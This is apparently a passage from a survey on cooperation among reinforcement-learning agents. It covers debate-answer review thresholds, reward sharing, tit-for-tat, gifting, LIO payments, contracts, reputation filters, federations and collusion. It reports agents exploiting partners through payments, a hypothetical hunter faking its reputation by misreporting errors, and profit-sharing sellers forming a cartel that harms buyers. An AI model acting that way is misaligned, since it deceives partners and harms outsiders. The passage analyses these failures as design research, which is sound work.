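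Another approach is to accept that some unanimous answers will be wrong and send doubtful ones to a person. Wang and colleagues had each model in their debates assign a probability to every option, then averaged these across the team. They used questions with known answers to set a threshold that the correct option would pass about 95% of the time. The system acts on its own only if exactly one option passes. Otherwise, a person decides.

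After the last round, the rule flagged a unanimous answer for human review if more than one option passed. This caught 81.9% of wrong unanimous answers but also flagged 31.9% of correct ones. Because correct consensus was far more common, a person would review about 1,095 correct answers to catch 480 wrong ones. In law, the rule hardly distinguished between the two, flagging 97.5% of wrong and 95.9% of correct unanimous answers. A simpler rule, which accepted an answer only if its average probability was at least 95%, did about as well overall, flagging 79.4% of wrong and 26.8% of correct unanimous answers.

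## Partners who do not share the group goal

The debating models all had one designer, who could in principle give them the same reward. Agents in a market or on a public road also meet partners trained by other people, some of which pursue only their own reward.

### How a selfish partner exploits a generous one

Suppose Agent A trains on the average of its own reward and its partner's, while Agent B trains only on its own reward. They play a one-round prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

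| A's action | B's action | A's own reward | B's own reward | A's mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A always cooperates, because cooperating gives it a higher mixed reward than defecting, both when B cooperates (3 rather than 2.5) and when B defects (2.5 rather than 1). B always defects. A's own reward is therefore 0, whereas it would be 3 with a partner like itself and 1 if A defected too. More training doesn't teach A to defect, because its mixed reward is 1.5 higher when it cooperates with B.

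Together the two agents earn 5 instead of 2, which might satisfy a designer responsible for both, but not one who built A to represent a single client.

Raising A's self-interest weight s can make matters worse. A cooperates with a defector when s is below 0.8, but with a cooperator only when s is below 0.6. At s = 0.7, it therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. Setting s to the game's self-interest level of 0.6 doesn't protect A from defectors either, because that level is calculated on the assumption that both agents share rewards.

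Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gives another reason not to train purely prosocial agents. An agent that meets only cooperation during training never learns how to respond to defection, and its designer can't predict what it will do when a partner defects.

### Cooperation that depends on the partner's conduct

When agents meet repeatedly, A can make its cooperation depend on its partner's past actions. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. The table shows discounted returns over infinitely many rounds at γ = 0.9.

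| A's rule | A's return if B always defects | B's return if it always defects | B's return if it always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 14 | 30 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If agent A plays tit-for-tat, agent B's best plan is to cooperate. Against a partner that always defects, A earns only 1 less in total than it would by defecting every time. To play tit-for-tat, A needs to see B's actions but not B's rewards.

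In a long game, where no single action counts as cooperating, a designer can't write such a rule. Baker instead trained agents to develop their own. In each episode, the program divides the agents into random groups and sets how much each one counts the rewards of others in its group. Each agent gets only a noisy reading of these relationships, so it can't be sure whether a partner shares its rewards and has to judge by the partner's behaviour.

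Baker then tested the agents without reward sharing or noise. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained selfishly defected against one another. Agents trained with uncertain relationships learned to cooperate with one another, and they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Reciprocity never emerged when agents shared rewards equally within their groups and knew the groups exactly. Agents trained with a plain team reward can therefore learn to cooperate without learning to stop when a partner defects.

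This method requires control over every agent's reward during training, but afterwards the agents only need to observe one another's actions. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) reports that cooperation can also emerge without shared rewards if agents train against varied partners. The agents learn to adapt to a partner within an episode, which makes them vulnerable to extortion. As each tries to influence how the other adapts, both learn to cooperate. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes an agent that sees only its own reward. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions and adjusts its Q-values accordingly.

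Retaliation lowers rewards when agents make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. Baker lists this inability to recover as a safety problem. A more forgiving agent would sometimes cooperate after a defection, but a partner can exploit that. In this example, cooperating remains B's best plan only if A forgives less than about 26% of defections.

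### Paying the partner to cooperate

Agents can also change a partner's incentives by giving it reward. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let each agent send a gift along with its action. They subtract the gift from the giver's reward, so in a one-round game an agent always earns more by giving nothing. They prove that the pure-strategy equilibria therefore contain no gifts and are otherwise the same as in the original game, so gifts can't make cooperation stable in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

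Gifts can still affect which equilibrium agents learn. In the stag hunt game, two agents that hunt together get 2 each, an agent that hunts alone gets a negative reward, and an agent that forages always gets 1. Both agents hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both foraging. The table shows how often agents learned to hunt together in 1,024 runs, with gifts of 10.

| Reward for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
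|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that gifts early in training reduce the risk of hunting. This explanation seems incomplete, because an agent in a one-round game receives its partner's gift whether it hunts or forages. Even with gifts, most runs ended in foraging.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, made payments depend on what the recipient does. Their method, LIO, repeats three steps:

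1. The payer observes its partners' actions and pays each partner an amount that depends on them.
2. Each partner updates its policy using its own reward plus the payments.
3. The payer calculates how different payments would have changed those updates, and adjusts its payments to increase its own task reward.

The agent that rewards its partners has to know that they are learning, and must see or estimate their observations, actions and rewards. When the agent also had to estimate its partners' policies, the method still worked but learned more slowly.

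Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game called Escape Room. One agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever, which lets another leave through a door and earn 10. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. Agents with an ordinary "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs, probably because giving a reward changes the partner's behaviour only in later episodes.

Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating. An agent can use rewards to exploit others, a risk Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Recipients in their experiments couldn't refuse a reward.

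### Who bears the cost

In that prisoner's dilemma, Yang and colleagues gave the cost of payments a weight of 0 in the payer's objective, so payments were free. The weight was 0.0001 in Clean Up, where one agent learned to clean while the other collected apples and paid it. Payments counted at full cost only in Escape Room. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that LIO's payments, unlike gifts, don't come out of the payer's own reward.

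When there are only two agents, one can still benefit from fully compensating the other for cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gives up at most 2 by cooperating, and its partner gains at least 3. If the partner pays the agent 2.5 to cooperate, both are better off than if the agent had defected.

In larger groups, agents can free-ride on one another's payments. In the earlier public goods game, a player who contributes $1 loses $0.50, and each of the other three gains $0.50. No single player gains by paying more than $0.50 for someone else's contribution. The three could split the payment and all gain, but each does best if the other two pay.

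Punishment has the same problem, since the punisher gives up reward and everyone benefits. Hughes and colleagues' envious agent protected the apples by punishing overharvesters, but the group lost a lot of reward in the process. Punishment may still have an advantage over payments, which have to continue for as long as they sustain cooperation. If agents stop defecting and the threat remains credible, punishment becomes rare.

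### Contracts need an enforcer

With a binding contract, no agent has to volunteer to reward or punish the others. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of a 2024 article by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, one agent can propose a reward-transfer rule before the game starts. If the others accept, the program enforces the rule.

Suppose the contract requires a lone defector to transfer 2.5 of its reward of 5 to its partner. The defector keeps 2.5, and the lone cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 0. An agent now earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whether its partner cooperates (3 rather than 2.5) or defects (2.5 rather than 1), so both agents cooperate even though each still maximizes only its own reward.

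The paper proves that agents maximise total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if they can observe the whole state and choose from a rich enough set of contracts. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy from any point in the game onwards.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. Without a contract, both agents defect and get 1 each. A proposer could offer a contract under which both cooperate and the partner transfers 1.9 of its reward to the proposer, leaving the partner with 1.1 and the proposer with 4.9. The partner still gains by accepting, since it would get only 1 if it refused.

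Contracts also require someone who can observe what the agents do and enforce the transfers. In a simulation, the training program does both. When the agents belong to different companies, a marketplace could hold deposits and deduct penalties, which is practical if it already records their actions. Baker notes that contracts over actions are also hard to define when cooperation takes a long sequence of actions. A late delivery, for example, is easier to define in a contract than a robot's reasonable effort to help.

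### When reputations are wrong

An agent can also limit how much unreliable partners influence its reward. In *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping*, Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025) trained simulated hunters to surround prey while saving battery power. Each hunter reports its prediction error, which is positive when an action turns out better than the hunter expected. A hunter's training reward is its own reward plus the average error reported by nearby hunters, so it learns to favour actions that help them. The training reward also includes a potential-based term for staying close to others.

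The filter counts only the reports of the four neighbours with the highest reputations:

reputation = w₁ × trust + w₂ × competence

Trust depends on how often a hunter has recently cooperated, and competence is 1 divided by its prediction error. With 20 hunters and 19 prey on a 13-by-13 grid, hunters trained with the full method earned 78% more than independent learners and 16% more than hunters using an earlier peer-evaluation method.

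These results don't show that the filter protects agents from dishonest partners, because the hunters were all alike and the researchers did not describe adding any dishonest ones. The competence formula also gives a score of 100 for an error of 0.01 but −100 for an error of −0.01, although both predictions are almost exactly right. Since hunters report their own errors, a dishonest one could gain a high reputation by always reporting 0.01.

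Trust scores also take time to change. If each new observation has a weight of 0.1, an agent with a perfect score still has a score of 0.59 after defecting five times in a row, so it can build up a reputation and then exploit it. A weight of 0.5 would cut the score to 0.03, but then a single misread action would halve an honest agent's score.

Reputations can be harder to fake when agents base them on what they see instead of on reports. Baker had three agents take turns playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs while the third watched. When a watcher first played against an agent it had seen, it usually defected against a constant defector and cooperated with a constant cooperator. In a harder test, agents had to remember a good partner while watching it play a defector. Afterwards they cooperated more with the good partner, but far from perfectly.

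### A federation that agents can leave

Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), let agents choose whether to join a group that shares what it learns. The group, called a federation, maintains two policies of its own. One aims for a high average reward, and the other for equal rewards. A member trains to maximise

own return − (λᵤ/2) × (distance from the average-reward policy)² − (λₑ/2) × (distance from the equal-reward policy)²

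Distance here is the difference between the two policies' parameters. The agent's own reward doesn't change, but the penalties pull its policy towards the group's. Members also send their parameters to the federation, which blends them into the average-reward policy. In the main tests, λᵤ was 1 and λₑ was 0.1.

Dong and colleagues compared members with non-members in three games about limited resources: Job Scheduling, Matthew Effect and Manufacturing Plant. Half the agents were members from the start. Non-members earned less on average in all three games, and Dong and colleagues conclude that opting out reduces an agent's own reward.

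The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It compares different agents in the same game, whereas an agent deciding whether to leave needs to know what it would earn by staying and by leaving. Members may also have earned more because they pooled what they learned, not because they cooperated. In the published algorithm, only members save their updated policy at the end of each round. If the actual program worked the same way, non-members would have been at a disadvantage in learning. The proof that the federated policy converges doesn't show whether joining benefits an agent.

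The finding is unlikely to hold where non-members benefit from the group's work. In the four-player public goods game, each player gets $2 if all contribute. If one player opts out and the other three still contribute, that player gets $2.50 and the others get $1.50 each. An agent is worse off for leaving only if the group can keep some benefit for its members, such as shared information or access to a resource.

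Clean Up would be a good test, because an agent that never cleans can still pick apples. Dong and colleagues tested their method in Clean Up and the harvest game, where it produced higher total rewards than the other methods shown, but they didn't report separate results for members and non-members. They leave to future work both free entry and exit during training and a measure of how easily outsiders can exploit members.

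### Harm to outsiders

Agents that share rewards can also cooperate at the expense of everyone else. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. One buyer will pay up to 10 and another up to 4. Each seller charges either 10 or 4, the buyers choose the cheaper seller, and the sellers split sales if their prices are equal.

| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' gain | Total for all four |
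|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4 | 4 and 4 | 6 | 14 |
| One charges 4, the other 10 | 8 and 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Both charge 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 10 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 10 counts as cooperating. Selfish sellers both charge 4. If they share profits equally, both charging 10 becomes an equilibrium, because a seller that cuts its price lowers their joint profit from 10 to 8. When both charge 10 instead of 4, the sellers' total profit rises by 2, but the buyers lose 6. A researcher who measures only the agents' rewards would record this cartel as a success.

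Baker found a similar effect in Oasis, a physics-based survival game for three agents with enough food for only two. Agents can attack one another, and those that die return later. Agents trained with random, uncertain reward sharing earned more and died less often than selfish agents, even though they shared no rewards in the test. But a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had learned to work together to keep it away from the food. Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly.

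The remedies for exploitation don't prevent this kind of harm. Reciprocity and contracts can both hold a cartel together by penalizing a seller that cuts its price. The designer can instead include outsiders in the group reward. If each seller trained on the total for all four parties, it would no longer be an equilibrium for both to charge 10, because either seller could raise the total from 10 to 14 by cutting its price. This requires information about what outsiders gain and lose, which the sellers may not have and may have no reason to collect.
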